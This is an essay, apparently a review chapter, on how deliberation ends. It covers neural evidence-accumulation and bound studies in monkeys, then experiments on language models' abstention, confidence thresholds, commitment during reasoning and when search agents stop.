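Many of the recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron there responds to a particular region of the visual scene. When the monkey is going to choose a target in that region, the neuron's average firing rate climbs while the monkey watches the dots, and climbs faster when the motion is stronger. A 2012 review, *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, describes how the rate reaches a common level just before the eyes move to that target.

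A bound would produce this pattern. Suppose a neuron starts at 10 spikes per second and the monkey commits when the firing rate reaches 40. If strong motion raises the rate by 60 each second and weak motion raises it by 30, the decision takes half a second with strong motion and one second with weak motion, but the rate ends at 40 in both cases. If the monkey always stopped after half a second instead, the rate would end at 40 with strong motion and 25 with weak motion. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) found a similar pattern when the evidence came from a series of symbols, some more reliable than others. A threshold on the neural evidence explained both what the monkeys chose and when, much as in Wald's test.

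However, the same pattern could appear in neurons that play no part in the decision. LIP might receive a copy of a total that another area computes. It might also be preparing the eye movement, and *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* (2017) argues that such preparation probably drives much of the build-up. The neurons might then reach the same level each time simply because the monkey is about to make the same movement. A better test is to interfere with the supposed bound and see whether decisions change as they would if the bound were higher or lower.

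### Ramps or jumps

A smooth average can also hide what happens on individual trials. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 10 to 40 spikes per second on each trial, at a random moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Averaged over many trials, the rate climbs steadily and passes 25 at 0.4 seconds, although the neuron never fires at 25.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted a ramp model and a jump model to 40 LIP neurons whose firing rates ramped when averaged across trials. The jump model fitted 31 of them better. The evidence was strong for the jump model in 25 neurons and for the ramp model in 6. If these neurons all jump together, LIP probably holds the outcome of the decision rather than the running total of evidence.

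In a published comment on that paper, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the comparison was biased against the ramp model. The monkey had watched the dots for between half a second and a second, but longer viewing did not make it more accurate. It may therefore have used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of the motion, starting at a different moment on each trial. The jump model allowed changes at any time but the ramp model had a fixed start, so a short ramp that began late would have looked like a jump. Shadlen and colleagues also pointed to experiments in which the evidence was a sequence of shapes. LIP neurons in those experiments changed their firing by different amounts after each shape, which a single jump cannot explain.

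Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) gave the ramp model a more flexible shape in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*. The model then accounted for about as many neurons as the jump model, but for many neurons the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were hard to distinguish from jumps.

Recording many neurons together gives a much clearer picture of a single decision. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys. The combined activity wandered up and down on each trial, and activity on different trials diverged over time roughly as a drift-diffusion process predicts. On trials lasting at least 0.67 seconds, activity up to 0.55 seconds helped predict what the monkey would choose and how soon. Earlier levels of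 activity added much less to the prediction once the level at 0.55 seconds was known, as expected if the later level already includes the earlier evidence.

This is good evidence that LIP as a whole carries a total that changes gradually. Individual neurons could still jump, because neurons that jump at different times on the same trial can together produce a ramp, as Latimer and colleagues acknowledged. That would matter little for a stopping rule that depends on their combined activity.

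### A burst that ends the decision

If LIP carries the total, something still has to stop the process. Stine and colleagues looked for it in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. In each session, they recorded 13 to 36 neurons there while also recording from LIP, and compared them with the 9 to 34 LIP neurons that responded to the same target.

Averaged over trials, activity in LIP and the colliculus looked alike, apart from a large burst in the colliculus that began about 150 milliseconds before the eyes moved. On single trials they differed much more. LIP activity drifted, while the colliculus also produced smaller bursts during deliberation, without any eye movement, on 10.4% of trials. A tenth of a second of extra motion affected LIP for several hundred milliseconds but the colliculus only briefly. LIP therefore seems to retain evidence that the colliculus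 does not.

The small bursts occurred during 18.1% of the largest sudden rises in LIP activity, but in only 2.1% of randomly chosen tenths of a second. A sudden rise on top of an already high firing rate predicted the imminent end of a decision better than either the rise or the rate alone. The trigger may therefore be more complicated than a bound on the level of activity.

Stine and colleagues then injected a small amount of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the colliculus on one side of the brain. Each side controls eye movements towards the opposite half of the visual scene. If each side also applies the bound for choices in that direction, the injection should raise one bound and leave the other unchanged. The monkeys should then choose the affected direction less often and more slowly. More surprisingly, they should also become better at telling the two directions apart.

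The drift-diffusion model shows why. With a drift rate and noise of 1, suppose the bound for the affected side rises from 1 to 1.32 while the other stays at −1. The monkey then chooses the affected side 87% of the time instead of 88% when that side is right, and 6% instead of 12% when it is wrong. It now needs evidence that justifies 93% confidence, up from 88%, before it commits to that side. Reluctance to look that way would not by itself make the monkey's choices follow the motion more closely.

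All three effects appeared. Choices of the affected side took 0.18 seconds longer on average, although simple eye movements in that direction slowed by only 0.05 seconds. In the fitted model, the drug raised the bound by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after an injection of saline. LIP activity also kept building for longer, and its average rate shortly before the eye movement rose from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second. One would expect this if LIP was still accumulating evidence but the mechanism that stops the accumulation had become less sensitive.

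Besides a higher bound, the model needed a shift in drift rate to account for the monkeys' bias. Stine and colleagues mention an earlier study that inactivated the colliculus and found a bias but no sign of a higher bound. They suggest that the animals in that study may not have been using a bound at all. If so, their own result is harder to generalise, because the colliculus would end decisions this way only in animals that use a bound.

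### Giving up the choice for a certain reward

These experiments measure when a monkey commits, but not whether it would rather hold back when unsure. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, tested this by giving two monkeys a safe alternative to answering. The monkeys watched moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds and then waited. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished. Looking at it always earned about 80% as much juice as a correct answer, while a wrong answer earned no juice and led to a short time-out.

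The monkeys did not know whether this option would appear, so they had reason to decide on a direction first. The experiment therefore follows the order of the two-condition rule, with the choice before the confidence check.

The monkeys took the certain reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every combination of strength and duration, they were also more accurate when they turned the certain reward down than when it was not offered. Learning that weak motion is rewarded less often could explain the first result without any sense of confidence, but it could not explain the second. Suppose that, at one level of difficulty, a monkey is 90% confident on half of the trials and 60% confident on the other half, and that its confidence matches its accuracy. It will be right 75% of the time overall. If it takes the certain reward on the 60% trials, its accuracy on the rest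 rises to 90%, whereas taking the certain reward at random would leave it at 75%. The same pattern appeared when the monkeys saw exact repeats of the same dots, so they must have been using something that varied inside their heads.

Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 LIP neurons. On trials where a monkey later took the certain reward, these neurons fired at a rate between those that preceded the two directional choices, even before the third target appeared. The rates varied too little from trial to trial for this to be an average of high and low rates. This argues against a simple switch between two states, but less so against Latimer and colleagues' jump model, in which a neuron that has not yet jumped stays at an undecided level in between.

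The monkeys' behaviour fit well with a model in which the monkey opts out when its probability of being right falls below a criterion. With its three parameters set from other measurements, the model accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy on trials where the monkeys refused the certain reward. The probability depended on both the accumulated evidence and the time taken, as it should when difficulty varies.

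This is some of the most direct evidence that animals use confidence to decide whether to act on a choice, but it is weaker evidence for a separate confidence threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 unit of juice and the certain reward gives 0.8 units, a monkey that simply maximises juice should answer when it is more than 80% confident, if we ignore the time-out. A monkey with a fixed threshold of 80% would behave the same way. Cutting the certain reward to 0.6 units could help to tell them apart, because the juice-maximising monkey should then answer when it is more than 60% confident, while the monkey with the fixed threshold would still need 80%.

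Interfering with the evidence changes confidence as well as choice. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) found the same opt-out pattern in two more monkeys. Suppressing neurons in MT, an area that processes motion, temporarily shifted both their choices and their use of the certain reward.

When monkeys choose when to answer, LIP activity reaches a common final level. As with a fixed bound, this leaves the question of how confidence can vary between decisions that end at the same level. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that shortly before the monkey reports its choice, LIP neurons still carry information about whether that choice is correct.

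### Silencing the parietal area

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, found that silencing LIP left monkeys' decisions largely intact, even though activity there closely resembled accumulation and correlated strongly with choices. If the total in LIP determined the choice, silencing the area should have disrupted decisions. The researchers concluded that such signals may be secondary to the decision.

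Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, propose instead that the rest of the brain compensates for the silenced area. They silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys, covering about one and a half times as much tissue as earlier studies that found little or no effect. Two of the monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets appeared first. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the side opposite the silenced area less often. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right only about 60% of the time when that side was correct, compared with 80–100% when the other side was.

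The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. A study that averaged over long sessions, or used monkeys that had already been through the procedure, could easily have missed the bias.

The effect in the early trials supports compensation as an explanation here, though compensation could be used to dismiss any negative result. LIP therefore normally contributes to these decisions, but the monkeys can learn to manage without much of it on one side. Silencing LIP mainly produced a bias, without the signs of a higher bound that followed inactivation of the colliculus. This fits the idea that LIP supplies evidence and the colliculus helps determine when there is enough.

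### Moving before the decision is over

Muscle recordings don't fit well with the sequence that the two-condition rule suggests, in which the agent finishes deliberating, commits and then acts. Dendauw, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *The Gated Cascade Diffusion Model*, recorded electrical activity in people's muscles while they made choices about moving dots, quantities, remembered items and words. The time from the first muscle activity to the completed response was longer when the evidence was weak. If the decision were already over when the muscles became active, weak evidence should not slow the movement.

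Muscles sometimes also show a small burst that is too weak to produce a response. In Dendauw and colleagues' model, evidence flows continuously to the brain's motor areas, but a gate keeps it from the muscles until the total passes a certain level. Leaving out a smoothing step, the input to the muscle for one answer is

$$z = \max(x - g,\; 0),$$

where $x$ is the accumulated evidence for that answer and $g$ is the height of the gate. The person responds when $z$ reaches a second level, $r$.

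Suppose $g$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 0.3, with a drift rate and noise of 1. The muscle becomes active when the evidence justifies 80% confidence, and the person responds at 88%. Between those points, the total may drop back below the gate, leaving only a partial burst. Even when the muscle belongs to the right answer, about one time in eight the total falls back to zero before the person responds. The small bursts in the colliculus may also be movements that start to form while the decision continues.

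A model of this kind still has a bound, at $g + r$, but the onset of motor activity is a poor marker of commitment. A researcher who dated commitment from the first muscle activity would date it too early and would sometimes record a commitment that never happened.

Deciding and moving might overlap only because one movement usually reports both the choice and its timing. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) therefore used a separate eye movement for each. Two monkeys looked at a blue target as soon as they had decided, which made the dots disappear. They then returned their eyes to the centre before looking at one of two red targets to report the direction.

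Accumulation to a bound explained both reports, and a model in which the monkeys stopped at a time unrelated to the evidence did much worse. Within LIP, largely different neurons tracked when the monkey would stop and what it would choose. Of the neurons that contributed to either signal, only 14% in one monkey and 27% in the other contributed to both. A brain can therefore represent which option to take separately from whether to stop deliberating, even when both depend on the same evidence. Changes in the choice signal tended to come before changes in the stopping signal, which suggests that the first influences the second, but the study did not test this by manipulating either one.

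### A bound with a location

Researchers usually infer the bound from behaviour, but the work on the colliculus gives it a possible physical basis. Impairing the colliculus made monkeys require more evidence before committing, while the evidence total in LIP kept building. The colliculus is so far the best candidate for a mechanism of commitment.

The candidate comes from a narrow range of decisions. The monkeys chose between two answers, and either one earned the same reward when correct, so their only reason to prefer one was that it was more likely to be correct. They were also highly practised. Kiani and Shadlen's two monkeys completed 150,558 trials over 200 sessions. If training produced the bound, it may not exist in animals facing an unfamiliar choice.

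Stine and colleagues think it more likely that decisions end in the circuits that carry out the resulting action, such as those for the hand when an animal reaches, than that the colliculus ends them all. That proposal is harder to apply to decisions that lead to no immediate movement. Dendauw and colleagues describe a signal in human brain waves that builds up like accumulated evidence even when people make a choice and never report it. Those people apparently still reach a decision, but a burst before a movement can't explain how their deliberation ends.

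## Experiments on language models: answering, abstaining and settling on an answer

Brain recordings don't yet show how deliberation ends when no movement follows. This is easier to study in language models, because researchers can read the probability a model gives to each possible answer and alter the activity inside it. In these experiments, an answer counts as right if it matches the answer key.

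### The same questions in four phases

Kumaran and colleagues gave 1,000 factual questions to four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones. The wrong answers ranged from plausible to absurd, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who won an engineering award in 2010.

In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four answers. The probability a model gave to its choice served as its confidence. The raw probabilities were much too high, so Kumaran and colleagues used another 1,000 questions to scale them down until they roughly matched how often the model was right. The models could not yet abstain, so this measure of confidence could not include any tendency to abstain.

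Phase 2 repeated the questions and let the models abstain. Phase 3 did the same with 500 of the questions while the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. In phase 4, the researchers stated a confidence threshold in the prompt and varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

No prompt in phase 2 stated a threshold, so Kumaran and colleagues estimated one by fitting

$$\log\frac{P(\text{abstain})}{P(\text{answer})} = \beta_0 + \beta_C\,c + \beta_D\,d,$$

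where $c$ is confidence in phase 1 and $d$ is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and abstain, which makes the right-hand side zero. For Gemma, the three coefficients were 2.69, −5.57 and −0.84. On a question of average difficulty ($d=0.66$), this gives a threshold of 38%.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Implicit threshold |
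|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 68% |

GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than it appears in the table. It is 56% when calculated from the published coefficients of a simpler fit that has confidence as its only predictor.

The thresholds also depend on the prompt, which included the advice "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. Even with this encouragement to abstain, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and Kumaran and colleagues excluded it from the analysis. That is too few abstentions to estimate a threshold well, but without it the results describe only models that abstain fairly readily.

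### How much confidence explains

Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than anything else they measured. With all predictors on a common scale, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the question's subject and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

Confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 means a predictor is useless and 1 means it predicts every abstention, confidence alone scored 0.11 and difficulty alone 0.02. GPT-4o skipped more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. A model that strictly skipped the questions it was least sure of should have gained more accuracy.

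Part of the missing explanation may be that these models have more than one kind of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered predicted abstention better still, and it contained relevant information beyond both measures, which the researchers haven't identified. The two-condition rule compares a single confidence with a threshold, so it is at best a simplification of what these models do.

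### Raising and lowering confidence

To change Gemma's confidence directly, Kumaran and colleagues first had to find a pattern of activity that corresponded to it. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. They used the difference between the two groups' average activity as the pattern, then added or subtracted it while Gemma answered new questions.

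Gemma abstained on 28% of questions without intervention, 66.5% when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% at the low-confidence extreme to 54% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if it was attempting questions it would otherwise have skipped.

The researchers built the pattern from the gap between Gemma's best answer and the option to abstain, so it may partly represent a tendency to abstain instead of confidence in an answer. Their estimate that changed confidence accounts for 67% of the effect has the same weakness, because it counts a change in that gap as a change in confidence. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the gap was negative. The estimate therefore treats nearly the same thing as both cause and effect.

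The experiment shows that activity of this kind controls whether Gemma abstains. A pattern taken from phase 1, when Gemma could not abstain, would be a clearer test of whether that activity is confidence.

### How closely the models followed a stated threshold

In phase 4, all four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and confidence from phase 1 still helped predict which questions they skipped. For GPT-4o, confidence and the stated threshold had about equally large effects on abstention. This is the best evidence so far that a trained model can combine its own confidence with a threshold it is given.

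The models did not follow the number exactly. For GPT-4o, the fitted confidence at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was

$$c = \frac{T + 97.6}{1.80},$$

where $T$ is the stated threshold and both are percentages. GPT-4o therefore needed 60% confidence when the prompt asked for 10%, 82% when it asked for 50%, and 99% when it asked for 80%. The instruction moved by 70 points and the model's actual threshold by 39.

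At a stated threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of these questions. No model should abstain at that threshold, because the most likely of four answers always has a probability of at least 25%.

At 80% confidence, DeepSeek should ideally have been equally likely to answer and abstain when the stated threshold was 80%. The published coefficients put that point at about 96% for a question of average difficulty. Leaving out the fitted effect of question difficulty gives 76%, which makes DeepSeek look much better. DeepSeek also responded very gradually to stricter thresholds, with a 40-point increase multiplying its odds of abstaining by only about 2.8.

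With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Most of the paraphrases worked fairly well, but choosing the most effective one makes Gemma appear to follow the threshold more closely than it would with a typical prompt.

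### Abstaining without regard to the threshold

Other experiments have found that models respond much more to being told they may abstain than to the confidence threshold they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions without answer options. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it.

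A model might ignore a threshold because it has no good estimate of its own confidence. To test this, Moon gave models a candidate answer with a stated chance of being correct, such as 80%, and asked them to give that answer or abstain. A model following the rule would give the 80% answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means strict rule-following and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04, so they failed to apply the threshold even when they didn't have to judge their own confidence.

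These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than most models in the four-phase study, so size could explain much of the difference. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Larger models can fail too when the prompt states only a penalty and they have to work out the confidence threshold themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above about 99%, but the models still answered almost everything.

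On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. Its decision to answer or abstain matched the one its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the right threshold to the stated confidence themselves, the score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, so the confidence contained useful information that the model wasn't using. But the confidence was also too high, and even with the right threshold the model scored below the zero it would have got by always abstaining.

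### Training a model to follow the threshold

Earlier attempts to train one model to follow any stated threshold had failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of the training method. For each question, the method samples a group of replies, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also divides each reply's distance from the average by the spread of the scores.

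Suppose half of a group's replies are abstentions, which score zero, and half are wrong answers. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, which puts it 0.5 below the group's average. At 90%, it loses 9 points, which puts it 4.5 below. Dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes both distances 1, so training discourages wrong answers equally at both thresholds. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the model had little chance to learn that the threshold mattered.

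He et al. removed the division and reduced the largest penalties, which would have made training unstable. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. A model with well-calibrated confidence that followed the 90% threshold would have been right on at least 90% of the questions it answered, so this one still answered too often.

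A flexible learned policy can end up without a working threshold even when the reward requires one and the model can learn to respond to it. Here, the training method discarded the difference between a small penalty and a large one. In the successful version, behaviour changed with the stated threshold, but this does not show whether the model calculates a confidence and compares it with that threshold.

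### Forcing an answer partway through

In the four-phase study, the models answered immediately. Many newer models write out long reasoning first, which raises the question of when they settle on an answer.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied when three models commit to an answer on mathematics, logic and science problems. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, they ended the reasoning, added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer and its probability. They treated the sentence that raised this probability the most as the point of commitment.

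Confidence usually rose in one big step. In 3,119 pieces of reasoning by the model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This sentence often came early, after 13–23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4, depending on the problems, and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to express doubts and check their work, but this had almost no effect on the answer.

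Averaging over many problems would hide such steps if they came at different times, as with the neurons in LIP. The smooth rise that *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports may therefore hide sudden changes too.

Scalena and colleagues kept only reasoning that raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, on problems the model got wrong without reasoning. This selection guaranteed a large overall rise in confidence, though it could still have been gradual. Forcing an answer may also make a model look more settled than it is, because it can't continue considering alternatives.

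In a further test, they changed a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning by small amounts. The answer stayed the same 95% of the time when they changed numbers after the supposed point of commitment, and 61% of the time when they kept only the reasoning up to that point and changed numbers there. This supports the idea that the later text matters less, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because in the first case the model could still read the unchanged reasoning that had produced its answer.

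If one sentence raises a model's confidence from 30% to 95%, thresholds of 50% and 90% would both stop the reasoning after that sentence. The exact threshold then hardly affects performance, and an observer cannot infer it from when the model stops.

The threshold matters more when a model assigns a fairly high probability to one answer and later switches to another. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b gave such temporary answers an average probability of 69%, so a rule that stopped at 60% would often have returned one of them.

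A model loses less accuracy if it stops reasoning only after its answer has stayed settled for a while. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model had reached its final answer. Stopping at the classifier's first signal preserved 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning and saved 39% of the tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces. Waiting for five signals in a row preserved 98% of the accuracy and still saved 26% of the tokens.

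### When confidence rises for wrong answers too

A rule that stops reasoning at 80% confidence works best if 80% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy early and late in the reasoning. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and starts out 60% confident in every answer. If reasoning raises its confidence to 90% on all of them without changing any answers, every answer passes the threshold and 40% are wrong.

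*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. The probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether or not the answer was correct. The paper attributes this rise to the reasoning gradually converging on a conclusion, which makes that conclusion a more probable continuation of the text even if it is false. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length alone does not explain the rise.

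On competition mathematics, by contrast, *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence rose more during correct reasoning and sometimes levelled off or fell towards the end of incorrect reasoning. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the mathematics study measured the model's confidence in each token of its reasoning, not in the final answer. A stopping rule could therefore work better if it also took into account changes in confidence during the reasoning.

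Self-reported confidence can also get worse. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), two models rated their confidence before and after solving each problem. On logic problems, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.34 to 0.47. A measure of how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones also fell from 0.77 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The second change is more serious for a threshold, because raising the threshold can compensate for a model that is too confident about everything, but no threshold can restore information that the ratings have lost.

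Some of the other evidence for inflated confidence is weaker:

- *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning raised the calibration error of o3-mini by 7 percentage points and that of Claude by 2. But these figures cover only questions that the models got wrong at every depth of reasoning, where any increase in confidence counts as a worse error.
- Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that models overestimated confidence more when they had longer to reason. The task was to guess how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, which is different from judging one's own answer.
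- Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested one small model on 47 trick questions. With the most reasoning, they report a calibration error of 0.015 and an average confidence 0.245 above accuracy. Both figures can't be right, because the calibration error can never be smaller than that gap.

Longer reasoning can also make a model less overconfident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found this effect on tasks with several correct solutions, where the extra reasoning may have given the model time to notice solutions it had missed. A single correction for reasoning length is therefore unlikely to work for every kind of problem.

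### Losing a correct answer

Further reasoning can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Many reports that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer don't establish that this is common, because they average only over the problems the model is still working on. Suppose a model is working on six easy problems and four hard ones, and would currently get all the easy ones and two of the hard ones right. It finishes the easy ones, and further reasoning raises its score on the hard ones from two to three. Accuracy among unfinished problems has fallen from 80% to 75%, although no answer has become worse.

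In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) studied six small reasoning models and separated changes in the models' answers from changes in which problems were still unfinished. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished problems fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the problems that remained unfinished improved by 8.5 points, but easier problems were finished and left the group, which lowered its average by 16.8 points.

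To measure the real losses, Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which this model would have answered correctly if stopped, and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of the points, so the losses came from the other 31.

A better stopping rule could therefore improve accuracy only slightly. Even a rule that used the correct answers to stop at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for one with 7 billion parameters. It would, however, have saved 39% of the tokens, which is a good reason to stop early when computing time matters.

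As Lewis argues, a model's current confidence isn't enough to decide when to stop. The decision also depends on how likely the answer is to be right if the model continues. A reasoning model can become less likely to be right as it continues, so stopping can improve accuracy as well as save time.

An experiment with misleading hints shows how much the two chances can differ. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into its reasoning with a claim to have found an error and a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time and usually matched the hint. When they let the model continue, its final answer was right 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the hint. A rule that accepted the answer given just after the hint would have stopped the model shortly before it corrected itself.

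## Experiments on language-model agents that act over many steps

A model that only reasons is limited to what is in the prompt. An agent with tools can also search, question the user, or try something and see what happens. Whether it should commit therefore depends partly on how likely another step is to help, which it has to judge from the steps it has already taken.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

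Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool and controlled when it worked. Each question needed two facts and had its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent had eight actions, each of which could be a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer. An answer counted as correct if its wording closely matched the answer key.

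When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's library. On some questions it failed every time. On others it recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result onwards, or worked throughout. It was therefore a bad policy either to give up at the first useless result or to never give up.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether that result was useful or useless. The original conversation didn't include the question or the answer, so they couldn't influence what the agent did next.

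The seven agents were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. All the models whose judgements the researchers recorded described a failing tool's results as useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. They usually kept searching until they had no actions left.

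When they first saw a paragraph with a needed fact, four of these five models called it useful 77–98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Most of the five were therefore not simply calling everything useless.

If the three smallest models had answered after five useless results, they would have been right 15–17% of the time, compared with at most 7% in their actual runs. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, whereas it answered only one of the 284 without this intervention.

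A strict confidence threshold could produce the same behaviour. If an agent answers only when it is at least 50% sure, and five useless results leave it 16% sure, it will search to the end even if the tool is unlikely to return anything useful. On this reading, the agents follow the two-condition rule, but the rule keeps them searching when they should have stopped by Lewis's test, because more searching was unlikely to change anything. The study doesn't report whether the agents answered whenever their confidence passed some fixed level, which would test this reading.

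### Evidence or the clock

Agents that do stop may be responding to the evidence or only to the number of steps. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of answering after two results and a 50% chance after five, whatever the results are. If the tool fails from the start, long runs of useless results always come late, when this agent is more likely to answer anyway, so it will appear to respond to them.

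Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories at the same step. After five results, for example, the agent may have called all five useless, or it may have called the second useful and the last three useless. The agent in the example answers half the time in both cases, so the difference is zero. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should answer more often in the first case, which makes the difference positive. A negative difference means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful earlier.

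The table gives this difference for the four openly available models under several prompts, and for a version in which the surrounding program decided when to stop.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
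| Budget and price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Stopping rule in the prompt | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Stopping rule enforced | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The negative figures could obscure some response to useless results, because it is reasonable to answer after finding something useful. A further analysis separated the effects of useful and useless results. With the basic prompt, each additional useless result lowered the three smallest models' probability of stopping to answer by 0.01 to 0.02.

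### What the prompts changed

The basic prompt did not include the eight-action limit or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was less foolish than it looks. The other prompts test whether the agents kept searching only because they lacked this information.

Telling agents that they could answer from their own knowledge barely affected Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but too readily. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

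When the prompt stated the budget and included a counter, the three smallest models often waited for the deadline, giving 51–79% of their answers on the final action when the tool never worked. Waiting is sensible if searches carry no penalty, since one more might help. But when the researchers doubled the budget, these models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, and they made roughly twice as many calls without being right more often.

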